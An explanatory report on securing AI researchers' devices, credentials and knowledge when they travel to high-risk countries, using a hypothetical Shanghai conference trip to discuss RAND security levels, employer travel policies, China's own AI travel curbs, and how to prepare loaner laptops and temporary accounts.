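# Travel and device security for AI staff visiting high-risk countries

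## What a travelling AI researcher carries, and who might want it

Travel security for AI staff means the precautions an AI developer takes when its employees go abroad with laptops, phones, logins and technical knowledge. It matters most in countries the employer considers high-risk because the state may inspect devices, tamper with them or pressure visitors to obtain technology. Aerospace and chipmaking firms have dealt with the same problem for decades. In AI, the things worth stealing range from ideas that can be explained in a short conversation to computer files so large that they are awkward to move.

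The organisers of a four-day AI conference in Shanghai have invited a hypothetical researcher at a US AI developer to present a paper that her employer has already published. She works on the team that trains the company's largest models. From her desk she can read the team's code, start jobs on the training cluster and query an unreleased model. Some of those jobs load model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. She has never needed to download the weights. She also knows an unpublished training recipe that lets her employer reach a given level of performance with far less computing power than its rivals use.

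An AI researcher might travel with her usual laptop, which holds a working copy of part of the training code, notebooks of experimental results, months of email and chat, slides from internal reviews, and a browser still signed in to a dozen company systems. Her phone has her work mail and chat apps, an app that approves logins, photographs of whiteboards, and the numbers of most of her colleagues. Her keyring holds a hardware security key, a small device that proves her identity when she signs in. None of this is careless by the field's standards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, lists local code, notebooks, chat logs and drafts of conference talks among the places where sensitive research collects.

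### Weights, credentials and insights

The model weights are the most expensive thing the researcher can access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids this cost. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights may reveal. Safety training would not hinder the thief for long, because the thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

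Weights are also large. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which is decent for a hotel, one terabyte takes a little over 22 hours to transfer. That leaves time for a monitoring system to detect the transfer, and RAND counts the size of leading models among the things that make theft easier to detect or prevent. But a terabyte also fits on an ordinary laptop drive, so a rule is needed to keep models off researchers' machines.

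RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of protection for model weights. From the second level up, weights are stored only on servers, never on local devices such as laptops. A lost laptop then contains no weights, and the company can limit who opens them, log each access and watch for unexpected copies. Someone who steals a laptop would still have to get past those controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that keeping weights on servers removes whole categories of attack on staff devices. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. The first thing to establish for the Shanghai trip is therefore whether the researcher's employer keeps its weights only on servers. The example assumes that it does.

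That leaves her credentials as the attacker's way to reach the weights. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a login token or a hardware security key. Tokens, the small pieces of data that keep a browser signed in, are the easiest to overlook. A copied token may let another computer in without the password or key. An attacker who gets into one device can also use it to reach other systems. RAND traces the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, to a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had existed for more than two years. The company can cancel a stolen credential in minutes if anyone knows it has gone, which it can't do with a copied file or an overheard idea.

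An algorithmic insight is a method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. It may concern how developers train a model, refine it afterwards or run it cheaply. The researcher's recipe is of the first kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 over a year, so a rival who obtained a full year of such progress would gain roughly as much as by tripling its chips.

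Some insights are tiny, such as the secrets Thiergart describes as "just a couple lines of code". Ten lines of 80 characters come to 800 bytes, about a billionth of the terabyte above, and a specialist could explain the gist aloud in about a minute. Others are too large to pass on in conversation, such as a complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines. An insight's size is not a guide to its value. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is compact enough that participants in the RAND study thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

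A thief can use stolen weights at once. Stolen insights, such as a training recipe, are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them, or to a middleman who can sell them to such a buyer, but they then improve every model the buyer trains. China has AI developers who could use them, so this requirement does little to reduce the employer's risk when a researcher visits Shanghai. A loaner device (a laptop or phone issued for one trip, holding only what the trip needs, and wiped or discarded afterwards) keeps code and chat logs out of reach, but it doesn't protect what the researcher remembers.

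Reported incidents show that these assets can be lost separately. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, which is a loss of insights. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then on limited release. This failure of access control gave outsiders use of the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these incidents involved a traveller, but they show that attacks and accidents can expose assets that are less protected than the weights.

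### Who might try

How much protection a trip needs depends on who might target the traveller. RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), a five-step scale of the resources behind a single operation. The 2026 study uses the same scale and adds five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget per operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
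|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | ISL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | ISL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | ISL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | ISL4 |
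| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | ISL5 |

The budgets are ceilings for rough comparison, and RAND treats the classes as points on a continuum. The top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. At the ceilings, 100 OC4 operations at $10 million each cost as much as one OC5 operation at $1 billion. A state with that capacity can target people other than heads of laboratories, and a researcher who knows how a leading developer trains its models could plausibly be one target among a hundred. Her four days in Shanghai would hardly justify an OC5 operation on their own, but they could be one step in a longer operation against her employer's model weights.

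The dollar figures may also understate the danger to a visitor. RAND notes that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs much less than developing the capability did. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working secretly from outside, and that security is much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. That warning concerns where companies are based, but the same reasoning applies to a visitor, who deals with the host state's border officers, uses its telephone networks and is subject to its laws.

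Some thefts need hardly any resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A stranger stands out less in a conference hall than in those offices, because the hall is full of strangers with a good reason to be there.

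The insight levels are cumulative, and each builds on the corresponding protection for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as monitoring software on laptops, encrypted disks, central management of phones, and sharing sensitive research only with people who need it. ISL3 bars personal devices and removable drives from AI research and divides insights into formal compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. ISL4 adds networks cut off from the internet and limits on staff, including strict rules on foreign travel. ISL5 calls for vetted personnel, physically separate facilities and no remote work on the insights. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

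One scenario in the study shows how the levels change what ends up on a laptop. A researcher who selects training data wants to know how a colleague's secret recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it. At ISL2, the head of the other team sends her a summary of the part she needs. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the first transfer of its kind triggers an alert. If she then flies to Shanghai, at either level she can lose only the summary. The researcher in the running example could lose the recipe itself, because she is on the team that wrote it. Compartments limit how many of her colleagues would be worth approaching and keep other teams' work off her laptop, but she still has to know what her own job requires.

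These levels are based on expert judgement, without field trials. For the 2026 study, RAND consulted 20 specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and held follow-up interviews with eight experts. They rated how feasible each method of attack would be for each class of attacker. The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 from the 2024 report on weights and six new ones. Four of the new ones could happen on a conference trip: watching or listening from outside a room, planting a device inside it, reading over a shoulder, and drawing out information in conversation. The group included many security engineers and managers, three specialists in human intelligence, and only one person listed under AI research, so its judgement of the threats is probably more reliable than its understanding of how researchers work. Its members agreed on the basic levels but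 disagreed about the upper ones, mostly about whether the protection is worth the disruption. RAND presents the benchmarks as a tool for calibration and warns against using them as a compliance checklist.

### Where the trip exposes her

In the order in which the researcher would meet them, the points of exposure are these:

1. **Border.** Officials may carry out a border device search, which means inspecting or copying her phone or laptop as she enters or leaves the country.
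2. **Network.** Whoever runs the hotel, conference or mobile network can see which services she connects to and may try to capture her logins or attack her devices.
3. **Hotel room.** While she is at dinner, someone may copy or alter a device she has left behind (an unattended-device attack), and RAND's authors credit capable states with standing arrangements for doing so.
4. **Venue.** Other people in the hall can read her screen, handle a laptop she has put down or hand her a USB stick with hidden software on it.
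5. **Conversation.** A friendly stranger, a recruiter or an official may make an approach, meaning contact intended to obtain information, access or later cooperation.
6. **Return.** An exit ban, an order that stops a person from leaving a country, could keep her in China, and if she does get home, a tampered device or a copied credential may give an attacker a way into the company weeks later.

### How well protected the developers are

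No outsider can look up a developer's security level, and the public estimates vary in quality. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter internal standard, which *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers, roughly corresponding to OC3. The company's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covers criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state programmes, but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The post disputes that Anthropic achieves even this much, because the promise extends to espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The exclusion matters more for a travel programme, since a researcher whom a foreign service has recruited or coerced on a trip comes home as an insider compromised by a state.

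On 30 May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the highest of RAND's levels, guessed that most leading developers were just finishing the second weight level and moving to the third. She thought a few might have begun on the fourth and some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that no company had said so publicly. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* gives a similar view, company by company. It accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has reached the second level, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above it, and finds xAI's claim to withstand motivated non-state thieves very implausible. By 2026 the estimate had risen slightly, with *Closing the AI Security Gap* putting leading companies at roughly the third level, with isolated measures from the fourth.

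Nobody places AI developers at the fifth security level. In 2024, RAND judged it unattainable, and the Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security first among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness.

All these figures concern weights, and there is much less information about insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most leading developers might already have the lower levels' measures in place. If the researcher's employer is at the third level for weights and the second for insights, its defences are meant to stop criminals and opportunists, but in Shanghai she would be visiting a country whose government can mount hundreds of OC4 operations.

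## Deciding who may travel where, and on what terms

When the researcher forwards the Shanghai invitation to her employer, the company has to decide whether she may go and, if so, with which devices and which access. A company with hundreds of travelling staff can't assess each trip from scratch, so it needs a rule. A workable rule uses two scales. The destination scale measures how easily the state there can inspect devices, tamper with them or press a visitor for information. The access scale measures what someone could obtain from the traveller's accounts or memory.

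Travel rules need to use both scales, destination and access. If they were based on destination alone, the head of model training and an office manager would face the same restrictions. The head of model training would also be barred from taking a holiday in Portugal if only access counted.

### Sorting trips by destination and access

The table below shows how a developer like hers could combine the two scales. "Prior approval" means a named security officer has to agree before the traveller goes, and anyone approved carries loaner devices. The outcomes are illustrative, and a company that expects more determined attackers would choose stricter ones.

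| What the traveller can reach | Ordinary country | Ordinary country, but an event likely to attract foreign recruiters | High-risk country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material, office email and calendar | Normal devices | Normal devices | Loaner devices |
| Internal code and research documents | Normal devices | Loaner devices | Loaner devices |
| Systems that store or load model weights | Normal devices | Loaner devices | Prior approval |
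| Valuable unpublished insights | Normal devices | Prior approval | Prior approval |
| Insights from several teams, or the power to give others access to weights | Loaner devices | Prior approval | Refusal |

A traveller who fits two rows gets the stricter outcome. The researcher can reach the weights and also knows a valuable recipe. Either is enough to require prior approval for Shanghai, but the company can do far more to protect the weights. It can suspend her access to the training cluster on the day she leaves and restore it after she returns. Nobody could then reach the weights during her four days in China by stealing her credentials or forcing her to log in. She will still know the recipe, so the approving officer mainly has to decide whether to accept that risk.

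Even an office manager with little access to sensitive systems should take a loaner laptop to Shanghai, because their usual laptop could pick up spyware there and then reconnect to the company's network. The company should also classify travelers by what their accounts can open, since job titles are a poor guide to access. A recruiter who once helped with a demonstration and still has a login to the model servers counts as having access to model weights until an administrator removes that login.

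A refusal need not last for a whole career, because insights lose value as rivals catch up. The eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. Suppose the recipe lets her employer train a model with a quarter of the computing power. A quarter is two halvings, so the field would make an equal gain in about 16 months without stealing anything. This estimate is crude, because the rate is a long-run average and a particular secret may last much longer or turn up in a rival's paper next month. Still, it suggests that a company should review each person's restrictions about once a year, and whenever that person changes teams.

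### How country lists are made, and where they mislead

Companies with international operations watch the US State Department's travel advisories closely, according to Princeton University's *Guide to the U.S. Department of State Travel Advisory System* (2024). The department gives every country one of four levels: exercise normal precautions, exercise increased caution, reconsider travel, or do not travel. It bases the rating on crime, terrorism, civil unrest, health, natural disasters, short-term events such as elections, and other risks, according to Business Travel News Europe. A "do not travel" rating also indicates that the US government may be able to do little for a citizen in an emergency.

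These ratings concern the safety of US citizens and treat theft of technology, at most, as a miscellaneous risk. A country with safe streets and good hospitals can therefore get a mild rating even if it has an excellent intelligence service, and a hurricane can raise a rating without making laptop tampering more likely. The department may also rate regions of one country separately, which makes sense for crime but much less for the threat from a national security service. Allied governments sometimes disagree, so a developer with offices in San Francisco and Sydney may get conflicting advice about the same trip.

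The advisories now carry a "D" indicator for the risk of wrongful detention, which comes closer to what an AI developer needs than the rest of the system does. ClearanceJobs, a US site for people with security clearances, treats wrongful detention as one of the most significant emerging risks for them. But a country that poses no detention risk to visiting Americans may still copy their phones.

The US Department of Energy, which oversees national laboratories, has put China, Russia, Iran and North Korea on a shorter list of Foreign Countries of Risk. This list is the better starting point for an AI developer because the department is concerned with the security of its research. But it does not distinguish levels of risk, and many states that are not on it can also search a visitor's devices.

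The University of Massachusetts deals with the mismatch by using separate designations for the two kinds of destination named in its *Criteria for Designation of High-Risk Destinations and Elevated Cybersecurity Risk Destinations* (2025). An AI developer could likewise keep one list for the traveller's safety and another for technology theft, and apply whichever is stricter for a given destination.

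All these lists sort individual countries, but many trips involve more than one. A researcher flying from San Francisco to a workshop in Bangkok may change planes in Shanghai. She may never leave the transit area, but if the airline cancels her connection, she may spend the night in a local hotel with whatever laptop she brought. UMass' proposed *High-Risk Travel Destination Request Review Protocol* covers travel "to or through" high-risk destinations. The simplest fix is a different route. If there isn't one, she should carry loaner devices, though a layover of a few hours leaves little time for anyone to target her.

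Conferences in third countries are harder to judge. If the organisers of the Shanghai conference moved it to Singapore, Chinese border officers would no longer handle the researcher's phone and no Chinese court could keep her from flying home. But she might still meet the same people at the same dinners, and an intelligence officer could also fly to Singapore. A list of high-risk countries would class the trip as ordinary. At their highest level, however, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply travel restrictions to both countries and events where the company thinks its staff could be targets for recruitment. The list of speakers and sponsors is more useful for judging such a trip than the location.

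### The terms other employers set

An AI developer can borrow much from employers that already have rules for travel to China. A policy at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, took effect on 16 July 2025, and Bloomberg reported it the following week from an internal memo. According to Reuters' *BlackRock bars employees from using company devices for China travel*, staff on business trips had to leave their company iPhones and iPads at home and use temporary loaner phones. They could not take company laptops or connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into the company's systems. On personal trips to China, they had no access to BlackRock's network.

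Reuters could not immediately verify the BlackRock memo, and a source familiar with the matter said the policy was not new. If so, it is more likely to be practical for other employers, because staff have already worked under it for some time. The rule, as reported, is the same for all staff, whatever their access. A fund manager and an assistant leave the same devices behind, so nobody has to rank colleagues and anyone can see whether a traveller has complied. But the rule does not address what a traveller knows. An AI developer could adopt it as a minimum for everyone and add conditions for the people who know most.

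Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, also concentrates on devices. Its staff should not take Lab-issued laptops or tablets to a Country of Risk, whether for work, on holiday or in transit. The lab's reasons include the tracking and seizure of government devices. It may grant exceptions for legitimate business needs through its normal travel-authorisation process, but staff must apply at least a month before they leave. This gives the security team time to review the trip properly, but it also rules out most last-minute invitations. That is a real loss in a field that moves as fast as AI, although a stranger's urgent invitation to a high-risk country should not be accepted quickly anyway.

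Sandia National Laboratories, where much of the work concerns nuclear weapons, has a procedure with more steps. Travellers send their destination and dates to a regional security officer, who replies with a security analysis. They use it to write a risk management plan, then request approval for the trip and for what they will carry by hand. They may not leave until an email confirms final approval from the Department of Energy. The same rules apply to subcontractors, and the Sandia employee in charge of a subcontract must keep them from leaving until the email arrives. AI developers also have reason to include contractors in their travel rules, because contractors can have the same logins as employees. Outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

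The proposed UMass protocol adds an export-control review, a legal check on whether the traveller would be taking restricted technology or know-how abroad. The researcher's published paper should pass easily, but the notebooks on her usual laptop might not. This check is separate from the security decision, because a legal trip may still be too risky.

### What AI security frameworks ask for

RAND's insight security levels include no travel rules until the fourth level. The researcher's employer, which protects its insights at the second level, could therefore meet its target without reviewing her trip. This is a weakness in using the levels as a plan, because a level chosen for the office may be too low for a trip to Shanghai. It makes sense to adopt the travel rules before the rest of the fourth level, because they require no new buildings or networks.

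At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want travel restrictions and prior approval for staff with access to insights, especially for high-risk destinations. They also want remote work limited to a few approved, fixed office locations. Staff could not then open protected research while travelling or from a coworking space, even if the VPN allowed it. This second rule is more useful for ordinary travel because it doesn't depend on a country list. It bars a researcher from opening her team's code in a Shanghai hotel or in a Denver airport lounge, even though nobody would have thought to ask for approval for the Denver trip.

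Two other measures at the same level affect conference trips. Reviewers check papers, blog posts and other external communications that might touch on sensitive research, and a company could easily extend this review to slides and a speaker's prepared answers to likely questions. An insider-risk team also compares records of travel to high-risk places with building-entry logs, unusual meetings and patterns of communication. An approval system would give that team its travel records, which it would otherwise have to piece together from expense claims.

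At ISL5, any trip to a high-risk place or event needs a security review and a senior manager's approval, and the company may ban travel entirely for some roles or to some destinations. Staff may discuss protected insights only inside approved secure areas. A researcher under these rules might conceivably go to Shanghai to present a published paper, but she could not discuss her current work with colleagues over dinner there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel policies among the measures that take a long time to prepare, so a developer that expects to need them should start early.

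*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework for withstanding the most capable states, has lighter travel requirements. The draft is dated March 2026 and appeared in May. Its contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The framework assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of model weights (SenL-5). At SenL-3, staff agree to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they agree to notify the company when they travel. Custodians at SenL-5 also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

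The standard's travel control, as written, requires notice rather than permission and leaves the details to a separate document on the sensitivity levels. That looks mild beside RAND's ISL5, but the rest of the design may partly explain it. Thiergart and colleagues put the protected models on a network with no outside connection, which staff can use only from physically secured rooms where two authorised people must be present at all times. A password taken from a traveller in Shanghai therefore couldn't be used from there.

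This design does much less to protect what staff know. The draft counts AI research among the assets that need protection, but it bases sensitivity levels on access to the protected models and security-critical infrastructure. Someone who knows the training recipe but has no access to the weights might be assigned a level with no travel obligation. A company using the standard would do well to put such people at a higher level.

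### Personal trips

A policy that covers only business trips leaves out personal travel. If an employer refuses to send a researcher to a conference, she can still fly to Shanghai on vacation to see friends, and she will have the same sensitive technical knowledge.

BlackRock and Berkeley Lab address the device risks of personal travel. BlackRock cuts off network access during personal trips to China. Berkeley Lab requires the same approval as for official travel if staff take a Lab laptop, even just to check email, but not if they leave it at home. Restricting only devices seems right for people who don't know valuable secrets, and it barely inconveniences them.

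US government employers also prepare the traveller. Before any personal trip abroad, staff at the Technology Transformation Services, a federal technology office, fill in a notification form, check the State Department's advice and review training material, according to GSA's *Unofficial Foreign Travel*. They must also arrange a one-to-one briefing if the destination is under a Level 4 travel advisory. People with security clearances must report foreign travel beforehand and attend a defensive briefing, according to ClearanceJobs. These procedures don't protect secrets directly, but someone who has heard how an approach usually begins is more likely to recognise one, and the employer knows to consider the trip as a possible cause if there is unusual login activity afterwards.

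The State Department's travel advisory levels trigger the one-to-one briefing, but they measure danger to the traveller, not the risk of technology theft. An AI developer should instead tie the briefing to its own list of countries where that risk is high.

It is harder to decide whether the company should also demand the right to refuse a holiday. RAND's experts include strict travel policies among the limits on employees' personal activities at ISL4, so they evidently have private trips in mind. Knowledge is just as exposed on holiday as at a conference, but some staff have parents in the countries concerned, and a ban would make them choose between the job and their family. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether employers can legally do the monitoring they recommend in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where several leading developers have their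 headquarters. A private company can require notice and a briefing for everyone with valuable insights, and keep refusal for the few people in the bottom row of the table. Going much further would lead staff to hide their plans.

### China's controls on its own AI staff

The strictest travel rules now in use for AI staff are those China applies to its own researchers. They began as advice in February 2025, when Chinese authorities warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting from the time, relayed in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials feared that visitors would leak sensitive technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, and that the US might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. A US developer considering staff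 travel to Shanghai would have similar concerns about leaks and detention.

DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports in March 2025, soon after the company's R1 model surprised the industry with how little computing power it needed. The formal reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web describes such demands as sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance, with little practical difference between the two. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* describes an earlier directive under which some other engineers had to report their plans for foreign trips but could still go.

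Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May 2026, people in advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval before going abroad, so just reporting a trip was no longer enough. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that Beijing had held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state companies for years. Extending the controls to private firms was new. Officials apparently chose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions rather than just for their employer or rank, but they published no criteria.

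In September 2026 the controls were extended to some families. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), published on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, summarises a Bloomberg report of 28 September about executives in AI and chipmaking whose work officials consider important to national security. The spouses and children of some of them now need permission even for a short trip abroad. The measure is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction. Officials plan to add more people over time. A precedent exists in rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Asia Times, the authorities have piloted a rule in parts of the country that requires employees in key posts at rare-earth producers to report their children's plans to study abroad.

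Most of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to two American newsrooms. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the May report, and DeepSeek had not commented publicly when The Next Web wrote about it. The September account fits the earlier ones, though it also came from Bloomberg. The reports are probably right about the general direction, but the number of people restricted and how officials choose them remain guesswork.

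Beijing seems as concerned about losing talent as about losing technology. In April 2026 Chinese officials demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. They also stopped the Manus co-founders from leaving China. Officials grew more worried about losing technology and talent after the sale, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's September report. Having companies hold employees' passports addresses both worries, because people who cannot leave cannot talk to foreigners abroad or take jobs with them.

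Travel restrictions may lead ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict, and may make those already abroad hesitate to come home. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. The restrictions also become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers, by The Next Web's estimate.

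A US developer can, without much harm, copy the practice of choosing people by what they know, regardless of rank, but it can't copy the rest. It has no power over an employee's passport or spouse, and if it refuses too many trips, she can resign and take what she knows to a local competitor. The lack of published criteria is also worth avoiding, because staff who can't tell what would lead to a refusal have good reason to keep quiet about their plans.

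The Chinese travel controls may also be a reason to make the Shanghai trip. If leading Chinese researchers can't easily travel abroad, a conference in China may be one of the few places where the visiting researcher can meet them. But the controls also make it more likely that the state closely follows the foreign contacts of the people she most wants to talk to.

### Visas and the alternatives to going

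Before approving any foreign trip, the employer should check that the traveller can get back. Someone who works in the United States on a visa may need a new one from a US consulate before returning, and a shortage of appointments or extra background checks can delay it for months. This can happen in Toronto as well as Shanghai, but in Shanghai the delay would extend a researcher's exposure from four days to months. With her access suspended and only a loaner laptop, she could do little of her normal work, and her manager would soon be tempted to restore her access, which the terms of the trip were supposed to prevent. An employer that sends visa holders abroad should decide in advance what they will do if they are stuck. The safest options are public or administrative work, or paid leave.

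Chinese officials also have wider grounds to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, according to *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026). These grounds now include certain technology-related violations. An employer should raise this with the traveller privately, well before she books.

The researcher could also give her talk by video. The paper is already public, and a 9 a.m. talk in Shanghai starts at 5 or 6 p.m. the previous day in California. She would avoid the border, the hotel and the local networks. She would still get questions from the audience and emails from people who liked the talk, but she could answer them from her desk, with time to think and a colleague to consult. She would miss the conversations in the corridor, which are much of the reason for going to a conference but are also where someone would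 try to get her to say more than she should.

Someone else could go instead. The best substitute is a co-author who has never seen the recipe, perhaps one at a university, since they can't reveal what they don't know. A colleague from a different team may serve almost as well if the company keeps information separate between teams. In a company where everyone reads the same chat channels, a colleague without formal access may still know most of the secret. The substitute also needs loaner devices and a briefing, because a stranger who can't get the recipe from the substitute may still find out who wrote it, what she is like and which conference she will attend next.

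The substitute should be comfortable saying "I can't discuss that" to a famous professor. Junior staff may find it hardest to disappoint an important person, even though they look like the obvious choice because they often have the least access. If the company keeps sending the same few people or keeping the same few at home, that also creates a fairness problem.

The decision is close for the researcher. The trip is short, the paper is published, and she could meet people who may be unable to visit her, but she knows the recipe and can't leave that knowledge behind. If she needs no visa to come home and the security officer approves the trip, she would take only loaner devices, have no access to the cluster from departure until the checks after her return, have her slides reviewed by someone outside her team, attend a briefing before she leaves, and not add a week's holiday in China at the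 end. A more cautious officer would offer her the video link instead, and that decision would be hard to fault. At a company that was serious about protecting its insights at the fifth level, she should expect to stay at home.

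## Preparing devices and accounts before departure

If the security officer approves the researcher's trip, the company should plan as though someone in Shanghai will copy everything on her laptop and phone. Her devices should therefore hold very little data, and the accounts she can open from them should give access to almost nothing.

US federal agencies have a standard rule for such trips. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency NIST, includes a control numbered CM-2(7) for people travelling to "locations that the organization deems to be of significant risk". The organisation issues them specially configured devices and applies further measures to those devices when the travellers return. Each organisation chooses the configuration, and NIST's examples are a sanitised drive, few applications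 and stricter settings. NIST repeats the requirement in SP 800-171, its standard for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information. The control is a good outline for an AI developer, but it covers only devices, and the traveller's accounts matter more.

If the researcher might need an export licence, she and her employer have to start about two months before the flight, because the government takes at least six to eight weeks to process an application. Caltech's *International Travel*, a university guide to export rules, also asks for two weeks' notice for a loaner laptop and three weeks for help with reviewing a talk.

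### Building the laptop

The IT team should start by choosing a recent, ordinary laptop that has never held research data. A retired research machine is a poor choice because an examiner can sometimes recover deleted files from the drive. The manufacturer may also have stopped updating its firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer before the operating system loads. A fresh machine prevents the simplest attack, copying whatever the last user left behind, but it doesn't stop someone from opening the case in a hotel room and adding a component.

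Next, the team wipes the drive and installs a system image, which is a saved copy of the operating system and a few applications that the team has built and checked. This removes malicious software from the drive, though an infection in the firmware would survive. The image should leave out anything the traveler can manage without for four days, such as programming tools, the company chat app and the program that syncs shared files. Each extra application is another program an attacker could exploit and another place for her to sign in.

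The team then installs all available updates for the firmware, operating system and browser, and checks for new ones the day before the traveller flies. Updates close flaws that attackers already know about, such as the one used in the LastPass breach. A well-funded state group may still be able to exploit a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

Full-disk encryption scrambles the drive so that anyone who copies it needs a key to read it. It works best when the laptop is off, because while the laptop is on or asleep, the key is in memory and a skilled attacker may be able to extract it. Travelers should therefore shut the laptop down whenever they leave it. Encryption doesn't help if an official makes a traveler enter the passphrase. Some countries also restrict encryption, so travelers should check the rules before they reach the border.

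The team loads the files for the trip only after that: the published paper, the reviewed slides, the programme and her bookings. A border device search would reveal these files and nothing else from her work. A presentation file can contain speaker notes, hidden slides, comments, the uncropped versions of images and the full spreadsheet behind a chart, so her reviewer should check the original file, export it to PDF and then check the PDF.

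In its checklist for trips with a high cybersecurity risk, Central Washington University tells travellers to move research data from their laptops to the university's cloud storage. This helps only if the laptop can't access that storage. If a researcher moved her notebooks to her company's file store but stayed signed in, anyone who took over the laptop could still read them.

### Why accounts matter more than hardware

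If a traveler signs in to her usual accounts on a clean laptop, within minutes it exposes the same data as her regular one. The mail program downloads months of messages, the browser fetches her saved passwords, and the code store gives access to every project she works on. An attacker who copies the laptop at that point gets all of this and her login tokens. She would be safer with an old laptop that had access only to an almost empty mailbox.

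Canada's Cyber Centre advises people travelling to high-threat places to ask their IT department about "burner accounts" as well as burner devices. For the Shanghai trip, the IT team creates a temporary account with its own mailbox and calendar and sets it to expire the day after she returns. The account belongs to no internal groups, so it can't open shared folders, chat channels or the staff directory. A colleague at home reads her normal inbox and forwards whatever can't wait, after removing anything internal. Automatic forwarding would be easier but would send internal mail to Shanghai unchecked.

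If someone steals the password to a traveler's temporary account, they can read a few days of harmless mail and see who wrote to her. They could also write to her colleagues in her name, so those colleagues should know about the account and refuse any request from it for files or access. She must not use the password anywhere else. Berkeley Lab also tells its staff not to reuse their lab password and warns that someone may ask them for it during the trip.

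Giving a traveler a new account doesn't make her old one any safer, so an administrator suspends her normal access before she leaves. In many companies this takes more than changing her password, which may not end open sessions or affect the keys that researchers use to reach a training cluster. The administrator has to end the sessions, revoke the VPN certificate, and disable the cluster keys and any tokens that her programs use to sign in automatically.

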